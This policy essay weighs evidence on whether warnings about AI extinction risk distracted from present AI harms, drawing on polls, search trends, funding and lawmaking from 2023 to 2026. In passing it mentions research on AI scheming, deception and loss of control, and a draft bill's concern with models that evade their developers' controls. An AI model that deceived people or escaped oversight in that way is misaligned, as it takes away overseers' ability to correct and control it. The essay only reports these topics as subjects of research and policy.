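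Psychologists call the opposite process affect generalization, in which fear of one thing spreads to others. A 2026 paper, *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, discusses both this and the finite pool of worry, and adds a third process, "rational prioritization", in which people deliberately compare dangers and temporarily set aside the less urgent ones. Critics of extinction talk often seem to have this third process in mind. Someone who believes that everyone may die within ten years can calmly decide to leave problems with hiring software for later, even if they have not run out of emotion.

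Sisco and colleagues found that people's worries about COVID-19 and climate change tended to rise together, and that seeing the two as related did not fully explain why. Worry about one danger may therefore raise worry about another even without a close connection between them, but this should happen more easily when both dangers come from AI. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment is consistent with this, since the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms.

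None of the AI experiments measured attention to present harms. If attention behaves as it did in 2020, extinction news could make people read or talk about bias less often without making them less concerned about it. That might still do damage, because politicians notice what people talk about.

### A test in which extinction came last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Respondents had to choose between messages, a method survey researchers sometimes use because rating scales let people call everything important. The lead author works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public about AI risks. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, three on each of six themes: jobs,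 children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction risk.

Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. On average, a participant saw each message about three times, usually alongside different messages. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least, and scores about zero if they pick it equally often as each.

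Jobs was the highest-scoring theme and children the second, while extinction risk scored lowest overall. Extinction risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Older people responded most to jobs and children, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality. With only three messages per theme, wording can affect the result. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality, considerably lowered the average for mental health.

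Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a serious possibility and want governments to prevent it. They nevertheless recommend that campaigners talk mainly about harms to jobs, children and relationships, because people can imagine these happening to them. They hope the resulting laws will also reduce the risk of extinction. Critics of extinction talk agree with this emphasis, though their goals differ.

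The test measures the order of the messages and how far apart they are, but not whether any of them moves people to act. Suppose one person would rate the persuasiveness of four messages 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of ten, and another would rate them 3, 2, 2 and 1, both with extinction last. They would give the same answers in the test. The low score for extinction therefore doesn't prove that it cannot distract anyone, nor does the competition between messages prove that it does.

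Trippenbach and colleagues also had no comparison group that did not see the extinction messages, so they could not tell whether those messages made anyone care less about jobs. The survey made respondents pick one of four messages as the most compelling, so anyone who picked a message about jobs could not also pick one of the other three, whatever they thought of them. Because the format forced the messages to compete, the results cannot show that the concerns compete outside the survey.

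A small change would make this a useful test. Half the participants could first read an article about extinction, and then everyone could choose among messages about biased software, job loss, hospital waiting times and taxes. Comparing how often the two groups chose the AI messages would show whether reading about extinction lowers or raises the priority people give to present harms when they have to choose. No published experiment seems to have done this, although it would be inexpensive and would answer the main objection to the Zurich study.

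The low score makes one version of the distraction argument less plausible. If extinction is the weakest of six reasons to sign a petition, it probably isn't using up much of the public's willingness to sign petitions about AI. But a subject can get a lot of news coverage without moving people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the May 2023 statement as the most successful attempt so far to win attention for AI risk, but say it produced no lasting public movement.

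### What people worried about in 2026

Polls cannot show what people would have thought without the extinction warnings, but they do show that concern about present harms was still common in 2026. In Pew Research Center figures reported in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026), 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 31% in 2021. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%. Young adults, the group most likely to be looking for a first job, became more worried in the same years that extinction became a mainstream topic.

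Job loss is one of the main reasons people worry about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 American adults in early June, reported by TeckNexus, 53% feared that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work. The figure was about the same for men and women, and across age groups and levels of education. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* compared 16 worries about AI. The three that ranked clearly highest were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which people already use AI for. The other 13 were close together.

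Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI made up 25% of all voters.

By those numbers, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 6% of all voters, although rounding makes the comparison approximate. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to whether someone treats AI as a political priority. If the belief does so little to raise the priority of AI, it is unlikely to lower the priority of other issues much. The poll is just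 as discouraging for people who work on present harms, because the same 6% includes every voter who ranked AI that highly because of jobs, scams or biased software.

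## Public attention, funding and research effort since 2023

Calling a danger serious in a survey takes almost no effort. Reading about it takes more, and funding or researching it takes far more, so competition between extinction risk and present harms should be easier to see in people's behavior than in their survey answers. *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) was the first attempt to look for it in behavior. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, complained that people on both sides had confidently claimed, without checking, to know whether one concern distracts from the other.

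### Searches and followers

Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to compare interest in extinction risk with interest in 14 other topics. Four were subjects, such as algorithmic bias and copyright, and the rest were people and organizations in AI ethics. A plain correlation would have been misleading, because big AI news makes people search for everything connected with AI. Grunewald therefore assumed a simple causal model in which general interest in AI affects searches about both extinction and the other topic, and interest in extinction may also affect interest in the other topic. Holding general interest constant is supposed to isolate that last effect.

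The table gives five of the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much interest in a topic normally varies. A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. The last column shows how much searches actually changed from the months after ChatGPT's release to the period after extinction risk became news in spring 2023.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction risk | 95% interval | Actual change |
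|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

Only four of the 14 estimates were clearly different from zero. Interest in extinction risk seems to have raised searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and lowered searches for AI ethics and copyright. The estimate for algorithmic bias, the topic closest to the critics' concerns, could be due to chance.

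Searches for 11 of the 14 topics rose after the spring of 2023, with AI ethics and copyright among those that rose most. Grunewald estimates that searches for these two would have risen further without the talk of extinction, so the increases don't rule out the distraction hypothesis.

Grunewald admits that the causal model is not accurate and calls the evidence weak. The model works only if nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. Interest in extinction fell after its peak that spring. If authors then started suing AI companies, searches for copyright would have risen as searches for extinction declined, and this would appear in the model as one suppressing the other. "Copyright" is also a poor search term here because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI.

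Grunewald also ran the analysis on well-known AI safety figures as a check, and the result casts more doubt on the model. Interest in extinction risk must have increased searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose call in Time magazine to shut down AI development helped put the subject in the news, but the model estimated an effect of only 0.1. A method that barely detects such an obvious effect could easily miss a real distraction effect, so the many results near zero are weak evidence against one.

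Grunewald also counted Twitter followers and found that people who work on present harms gained them at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, all had sudden jumps. Whittaker had complained that June that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the real problem for regulators. The dispute evidently brought these critics an audience, though some new followers may have been drawn by the dispute itself and learned little about biased software.

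Environmental policy has a longer record of addressing both present and future harms. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths now, while much of the harm from climate change lies ahead. Grunewald cites Santosh Harish, who works on air pollution, for the view that concern about climate change did not distract from air pollution. On this view, rich countries took up climate change after they had dealt with much of their dirty air, and poor countries never forgot about theirs. Grunewald points out that a fall in pollution deaths would not rule out distraction, because deaths might have fallen faster without the concern about climate change.

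### News coverage

Critics who say that extinction dominates the debate are usually referring to news coverage. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, 16,312 articles described some negative effect of AI, and each could count towards several categories. Risks to society, such as job loss and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of these articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% and privacy in 13.6%, each nearly twice the share for existential risks.

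This is strong evidence that extinction had not taken over the news. It is weaker evidence about distraction, because the study pools articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Coverage of discrimination could have dipped in the summer of 2023, when extinction was in the headlines, without noticeably changing the totals. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so free news sites are probably overrepresented.

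In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at six countries, using a language model to sort 12,385 articles into seven kinds of risk. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles covered economic and environmental harm, 31.1% malicious use, 20.2% discrimination and toxic content, and 19.5% misinformation. Another 20.0% covered the safety and failures of AI systems, a category that includes both extinction and ordinary malfunctions, so the study gives no separate figure for extinction.

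When American outlets covered the safety of AI systems, right-leaning ones concentrated on loss of control and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable products. Right-leaning outlets also mentioned discrimination or toxic content more often, in 36.1% of their articles compared with 24.9% at left-leaning outlets, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extinction coverage crowded out coverage of discrimination. They often meant something different by discrimination, such as chatbots that favor the left or a Google image generator that drew America's founders as people of color. Right-leaning outlets also gave the least coverage to economic and environmental harm (25.7%). Politics explains both patterns better than competition with extinction coverage does.

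### Grants for work on present harms

Grunewald's funding data come from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major supporters of AI ethics. In 2021, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. At the same time, Ford's annual support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. MacArthur made new grants in 2023 to the Algorithmic Justice League and AI for the People, another campaign group, but Grunewald lists no renewal of its 2021 grant to DAIR.

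Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may reflect priorities from before the spring, and the MacArthur grants may have been made before then. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but a slower decline would have shown up only later. The large joint pledges that followed are therefore more useful for checking whether one occurred.

On November 1, 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would spend more than $200 million to address present harms, but they did not say by when. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, promised $500 million over five years. Its members include Ford, Mellon, Omidyar, Packard and the MacArthur Foundation, which says the money will support work on democracy, education, labor, the arts and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) described the aim as reducing wealthy developers' control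 over AI.

An average of $100 million a year would be a large sum for AI ethics, but it may not all be new money. Granted AI, a company that helps organizations find grants, explains that each foundation spends part of the $500 million through its existing programs and puts the rest into a shared fund. The foundations may have spent some of the program money on AI anyway. An earlier Chronicle of Philanthropy article put philanthropic commitments to ethical AI in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

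The shared fund has started slowly. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million in first awards and $10 million reserved for an open call. Causeartist, a website about social enterprise, lists AI Now and DAIR among nine groups that received $500,000 each. Both have prominently made the distraction argument and were still receiving new funding three years after the extinction statement.

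### Grants for AI safety

Funding for AI safety has grown much faster. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each of 13 funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The totals in the table are the sums of those estimates.

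| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| All AI safety funders on the list by Manifund | – | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |
| Humanity AI, yearly average of its pledge | – | – | $100 million |

The totals count some money twice, since funders sometimes give through one another, and several entries are guesses. But AI safety's philanthropic income seems to have roughly tripled in a year and is now many times larger than Humanity AI's average. The true ratio between the two fields is probably smaller, because the table compares nearly every known AI safety funder with a single coalition and leaves out other foundations and the governments and universities that pay for research on fairness and privacy.

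The categories are also not fully distinct. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026 through a program that includes AI's impact on young people, which is a present harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on extinction risk, recommended $8.02 million of its $63.13 million this year through its Fairness Track. On the other side, some of Humanity AI's money for education and the arts may pay for good uses of AI rather than work against any harm.

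Someone who thinks present harms are more urgent can reasonably call this imbalance a mistake. It would be evidence of distraction only if AI ethics would otherwise have received some of the money, which is unlikely given who most of the donors are. Moskovitz and Tuna fund most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn fund this year's main Survival and Flourishing Fund round. Ford, MacArthur and Mellon spend their own endowments, so a larger grant from Moskovitz doesn't reduce their budgets.

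Coefficient Giving's AI budget competes more obviously with its other causes, but funding for these has grown too. It raised its spending on biosecurity from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million by September 2026, and says it is significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. In August it made its largest grant ever to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to Manifund. Coefficient Giving attributes the urgency of its AI spending mainly to rapid progress in AI, including AI agents that write software, and to the growth of AI companies' revenue, so public warnings about extinction don't obviously explain its AI budget.

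The two groups of funders overlap slightly. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists to reduce AI's risks. Packard belongs to Humanity AI, so this money could have gone to AI ethics. It is less than 0.5% of Humanity AI's yearly average.

Competition for donors who have not yet chosen a cause could matter more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) appealed to new philanthropists less than two weeks before Humanity AI's launch, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving said it was preparing for a possible wave of new money. A newly rich donor who wants to do something about AI might well consider both fields, and a persuasive warning about extinction could decide which one they fund. The funding figures can't show how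 often this happens, because grants that donors considered but never made are not recorded.

Funding can also draw researchers away from AI ethics and into AI safety, even when employers in the two fields have never shared a donor. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. A young computer scientist might then choose a well-paid job in AI safety over an insecure one in AI ethics.

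### Growth in one field and loss in the other

If AI safety were drawing researchers away, work on present harms should have shrunk or stalled. The best data for testing this comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which argues that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Growth accelerated between 2023 and 2024, when the count rose from 160 to 580. This fits the idea that the events of 2023 drew people into the field, but the success of large language models, which most of these papers study, would also explain it.

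The number of AI ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, while the conferences as a whole roughly tripled in size. Ethics papers made up between 5% and 7% of the total every year. AI safety grew faster and overtook ethics in 2025. Most of its gain in share must have come at the expense of papers on neither subject, which make up the great majority.

The seven general conferences on machine learning and language give the critics some support. Silva reports that ethics fell to 4.2% of papers there in 2025, while safety reached 6.4%. But about 40% of ethics papers in 2020 to 2022 appeared at specialist ethics conferences, which implies that ethics made up only about 3% of papers at the general ones in 2020, so any such fall must be from a later peak. Safety research could have displaced ethics research since then, but these numbers would also fit if growth in ethics research had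 begun to level off.

Silva's main subject is anti-Black racism, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva's definitions classify most work on social bias as ethics, which explains part of the gap, but even safety papers that tested models for harmful or untrustworthy output almost never dealt with race. That is a fair criticism of a field that claims to protect everyone. It does not show that research on racism suffered, since race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025.

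### How much AI safety research concerns extinction

The growth of AI safety is also a poor measure of how much effort goes into preventing extinction. Silva counted just 28 papers on controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three quarters of safety papers were about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Fear of extinction inspired more than these 28 papers, because many researchers study models' internal workings to catch a dangerous one. But the same work can help with present harms, for example by making a chatbot harder to trick into giving abusive answers.

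*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) found a similar pattern in older research. It reviewed 383 AI safety papers from a search covering work up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs that cause a system to make mistakes, and the next largest with why it is difficult to monitor what a system is doing. The smallest covered "undesirable behavior", including whether an AI would let people correct it, which is a central question in the extinction debate. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that the public has come to see AI safety as only about extinction.

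Their method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. They searched for words such as "robust", which brought in much ordinary engineering research, and they mostly left out papers that were not peer-reviewed. They also excluded online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Silva put most research on robustness in a separate category and still found few papers on catastrophe, so the conclusion does not depend entirely on the search terms.

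### Whether researchers move between the fields

Roytburg and Miller, whose study found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one category, also measured how far apart the two fields are. They linked researchers who had written a paper together and counted the steps from one person to another. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected, somewhat less than the 21.5% they found after shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random.

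They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that concentration is therefore normal for a co-author network, where a few prolific people have written with many of the others, and has little to do with a split between safety and ethics.

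Roytburg and Miller did not study citations, which they considered too noisy a sign of influence, so their results don't show how much each side reads the other. The results also don't show whether people have switched sides. A researcher who gave up work on biased hiring software in 2023 to study superintelligence would have used the vocabulary of both fields, so they would appear in the data as "mixed", like someone who works on both at once. Following individual researchers from year to year would separate the two cases, and the conference records these studies used already contain the necessary names and dates.

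## Whether lawmakers neglected present harms

Lawmakers have limited time, so if extinction talk has displaced work on present harms anywhere, government is a likely place. Governments made a series of well-documented decisions about AI between 2023 and 2026. For each, one can ask what they added or dropped, and whether talk of extinction explains the change better than other pressures do.

### The agenda at Bletchley Park

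The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. It concentrated on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, and on the dangers of misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate against people and automate jobs on a large scale. It said these problems were "best addressed" through international work already under way at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and through each country's own policies.

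This is a reasonable way to plan a two-day meeting of about 100 people. Swoboda and colleagues defend it with a comparison to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. But the defense works only if someone was dealing with the other problems.

More than 100 organizations and experts criticized the summit in an open letter to Sunak two days before it began. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted ministers to discuss algorithms that fire workers, lenders that profile applicants by postcode, and police forces that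 try to predict crime. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped organize the letter, added that British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias by using such systems.

The letter complained about both the guest list and the agenda. It described the involvement of civil society as "selective and limited", which was accurate. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, which signed the letter, attended both days. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023), she warned government leaders and company executives that a handful of firms were entrenching their power over the economy. Britain's unions, however, complained that they had no proper representation.

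The agenda was narrow, but it was less about extinction than the letter implied. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarizes the first day's eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and harm to society, including election disruption and inequality. The other four were about what companies, governments and scientists should do. Even in the session on loss of control, participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk. They thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would escape human oversight, though the evidence was too thin to rule it out. The chair's statement from the UK government nevertheless described misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", so the summit did not give present harms top priority.

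Some critics thought that the word "frontier" itself diverted attention from existing AI. Four AI companies had founded an industry body that July and defined frontier models as those exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, objected that the term "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention". That was a fair reading of the companies' definition, but the British one was broader. It covered models that "match or exceed" the best available, and the roundtable on misuse discussed GPT-4, which millions of people were already using.

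### Harris's speech and what Britain did next

On the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London that shared many critics' concern about present harms. In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she describes an old man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm and asks, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased face recognition. She also accepted that AI-made bioweapons could endanger humanity, and argued that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum" of risk.

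This was deliberate. A White House official told reporters that defining AI safety this way was one of the speech's three goals (The American Presidency Project, 2023). Harris also used the occasion to announce the foundations' $200 million pledge. The foundations might have made the pledge anyway, but a summit about extreme risks gave it a large international audience.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, the main institution to come out of the summit, covered present harms at first. Britain created it to test advanced models, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for its early tests. One was "societal impacts", including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and another was loss of control. Without the fear of extreme risks, Britain might well not have created an institute that could test models for bias.

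The government's promise to deal with other harms elsewhere is harder to defend. In a March 2023 policy paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply some general principles to AI but gave them no new legal powers. While Britain was hosting summits on frontier AI, the government was also taking a data protection bill through Parliament that would loosen the limits on fully automated decisions about people. Those limits were one of the main protections against the harms in the civil-society letter. The bill fell when Sunak called an election in 2024, but the next government brought back a similar change, which became law in 2025.

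The timing counts against distraction as the cause. Ministers first introduced the bill in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT and almost a year before the extinction statement, to cut the cost of complying with rules inherited from the European Union. Extinction talk could have helped them by distracting potential objectors, but the objectors named in the letter were plainly still paying attention.

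### The American order and the European act

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, the same day as the open letter to Sunak and five months after the extinction statement. The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. It also started a program for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, and told federal agencies to help prevent discrimination by landlords and in public benefits. This range suggests that extinction talk had not displaced concern about present harms in Washington. Harris presented the order as building on the administration's AI Bill of Rights, a voluntary document from 2022 about problems such as discrimination and privacy. In several areas the order went further, by giving agencies instructions and deadlines.

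The order might have covered bias in more detail if it had fewer pages on weapons. But officials in different departments did most of the work on these two subjects, and a pathogen expert at one agency would not otherwise have been drafting guidance for landlords at another.

The EU's AI Act is a better test, because it was already being negotiated when extinction risk became news. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021 as a law about how people use AI. The proposal banned a few practices and set strict requirements for software that affects people's jobs, credit, education or treatment by the police. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament voted for a longer list of bans. The final law, adopted in 2024, includes bans that were not in the 2021 proposal. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, with narrow exceptions,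 and no one may build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet.

Between 2021 and 2024, lawmakers also added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which in the Act's preamble include weapons, loss of control and harmful bias.

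Critics can fairly point to the time lawmakers spent on general-purpose models. In the last weeks of negotiations over the EU's AI Act in 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models. The dispute took up the time of negotiators who also had to decide when the police could use face recognition, and digital rights groups thought the exceptions in the final deal were far too wide. But the three governments mainly feared that European AI companies would fall behind, and the disputed rules also covered ordinary matters such as technical documentation. ChatGPT's success would have forced Europe to have much of this argument even if nobody had talked about extinction.

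A later decision looks more like the pattern critics describe. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, by up to 16 months. The duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply that August. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It was also under heavy pressure to reduce the burden on business. Rules that apply to thousands of employers, banks and schools have many more opponents than rules that apply to a few model developers, so the high-risk rules would be easier to delay even without any concern about extinction.

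### California in 2024 and 2025

People who reject the distraction argument often cite California in 2024, when Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and let the state sue them over disasters. Swoboda and colleagues report that Newsom worried about the burden on companies and argued that a bill about the largest models overlooked smaller, specialized ones that might be just as disruptive. The second reason he gave for the veto is close to what critics of extinction talk had been saying since 2023.

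Another bill that year, AB 2930, complicates the example. It would have made companies check decision-making software for discrimination, but it died in the legislature at the end of August without a final vote. Business groups had opposed it and a similar bill in 2023, and that is probably enough to explain its failure, though SB 1047 was taking up a lot of lobbyists' and reporters' time that summer. A federal judge also blocked one of the deepfake laws on free-speech grounds within weeks of its signing.

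In autumn 2025 Newsom did nearly the reverse. He signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents, and vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. But SB 53 required much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, and Newsom objected that SB 7's restrictions were too broad. That autumn he also signed a law on companion chatbots, including what they must do when a user talks about suicide. The decisions on SB 53 and SB 7 could be presented as a clear case of distraction only if these facts were left out. In both years, a bill's cost to business predicts his decision better than whether it concerned the present or the future.

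### Narayanan's change of mind

In May 2023, Arvind Narayanan and two co-authors published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which questioned the extinction statement. In April 2025, responding to Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and that he had believed this for more than a year.

Narayanan separated two worries that critics often treat as one. The experiments tested only the first, which is whether a person who hears about extinction cares less about bias. The second is whether a strong AI safety coalition leaves the AI ethics coalition with less influence when they lobby governments.

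He thought the second worry had not come true either. Since Biden's order, he wrote, the two coalitions had often benefited from each other "despite their general unwillingness to work together". In the case of the order, people who feared bioweapons and people who feared biased benefits software both wanted the White House to act on AI, and each group's pressure helped produce a document that contained the other's demands.

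A prominent critic's decision to give up an argument that suited him carries some weight. But the post was short, named only one example, and did not try to count the cases in which one side lost. Addressing both concerns in the same document also has a drawback, because a new president can cancel everything in it with one signature.

### How bias left the British institute's remit

On February 14, 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. His claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which listed discrimination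 among the first things to test for, although the institute may never have done much of that testing.

Loss of control stayed in the agency's remit. In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. Of all the decisions since 2023, this change of remit comes closest to what the distraction argument predicts, because one public body was responsible for both kinds of harm and dropped bias while keeping the speculative one. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

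The institute also gained work on present harms. It set up a team on criminal misuse, with AI-made images of child sexual abuse among its first subjects, and the government named fraud as another concern. The change moved the institute away from harms that companies and public bodies cause through unfair decisions, and towards harms that criminals and hostile states cause on purpose.

The government gave national security, crime and economic growth as its reasons. Fortune (2025) offered another explanation by comparing Kyle's language with that of the Trump administration, which was then urging other countries not to be too cautious about AI. The government also paired bias with freedom of speech, which seemed meant to reassure Americans who regarded work on bias as censorship.

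The order of events also fits poorly with the critics' argument. The institute's remit included bias in November 2023, when extinction was at its most prominent in British politics. Bias was removed 15 months later, when ministers mostly wanted to talk about growth. Talk of extinction could still have had a delayed effect. An institute that ministers had founded because of extreme risks would naturally hire people who study them, and bias would then be the easiest part of its work to give up.

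### Washington's retreat from both agendas

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended both the reporting of safety tests and the instructions on discrimination. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of the American institute that Harris had announced in London.

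The Trump administration treated the two agendas somewhat differently. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guidance on AI risk. It also called for officials to test the most powerful models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. As in Britain, the government dropped bias from its agenda but kept some work on catastrophic misuse as a security matter.

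Extinction talk is a poor explanation for this. Trump's party had been fighting diversity programs in universities, companies and the civil service for years, and it objected to work on algorithmic bias for the same reasons. Some people in AI safety make the opposite complaint to the critics', saying that their association with AI ethics made Washington suspicious of the word "safety" and kept them from being heard. They have no better evidence of cause than the critics do, but either concern could have displaced the other.

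In May 2025 Congress addressed a present harm by passing the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Congress passed no equivalent law on extinction risk. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Trump had mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves, although he had become more open to further safeguards. Democrats had just won back control of Congress and were stressing the need to regulate AI.

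### Anthropic's draft bill and the states

The federal government was mostly inactive on AI, so the states wrote many of America's rules. Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is therefore the most concrete way one agenda could displace another, and it would not require anyone to be distracted. If Congress passed a law that dealt only with catastrophes but stopped the states from regulating AI at all, people rejected by a biased hiring program could lose the protection of their state's law and get nothing in return.

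In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Software that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not qualify, however much they lost.

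The effect on present harms therefore depends on which state laws the bill would override. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which govern frontier AI. The draft explicitly spares laws on child safety and some other subjects. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, added that states would keep their whistleblower laws and ordinary liability rules, and that any ambiguous wording favored the states (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

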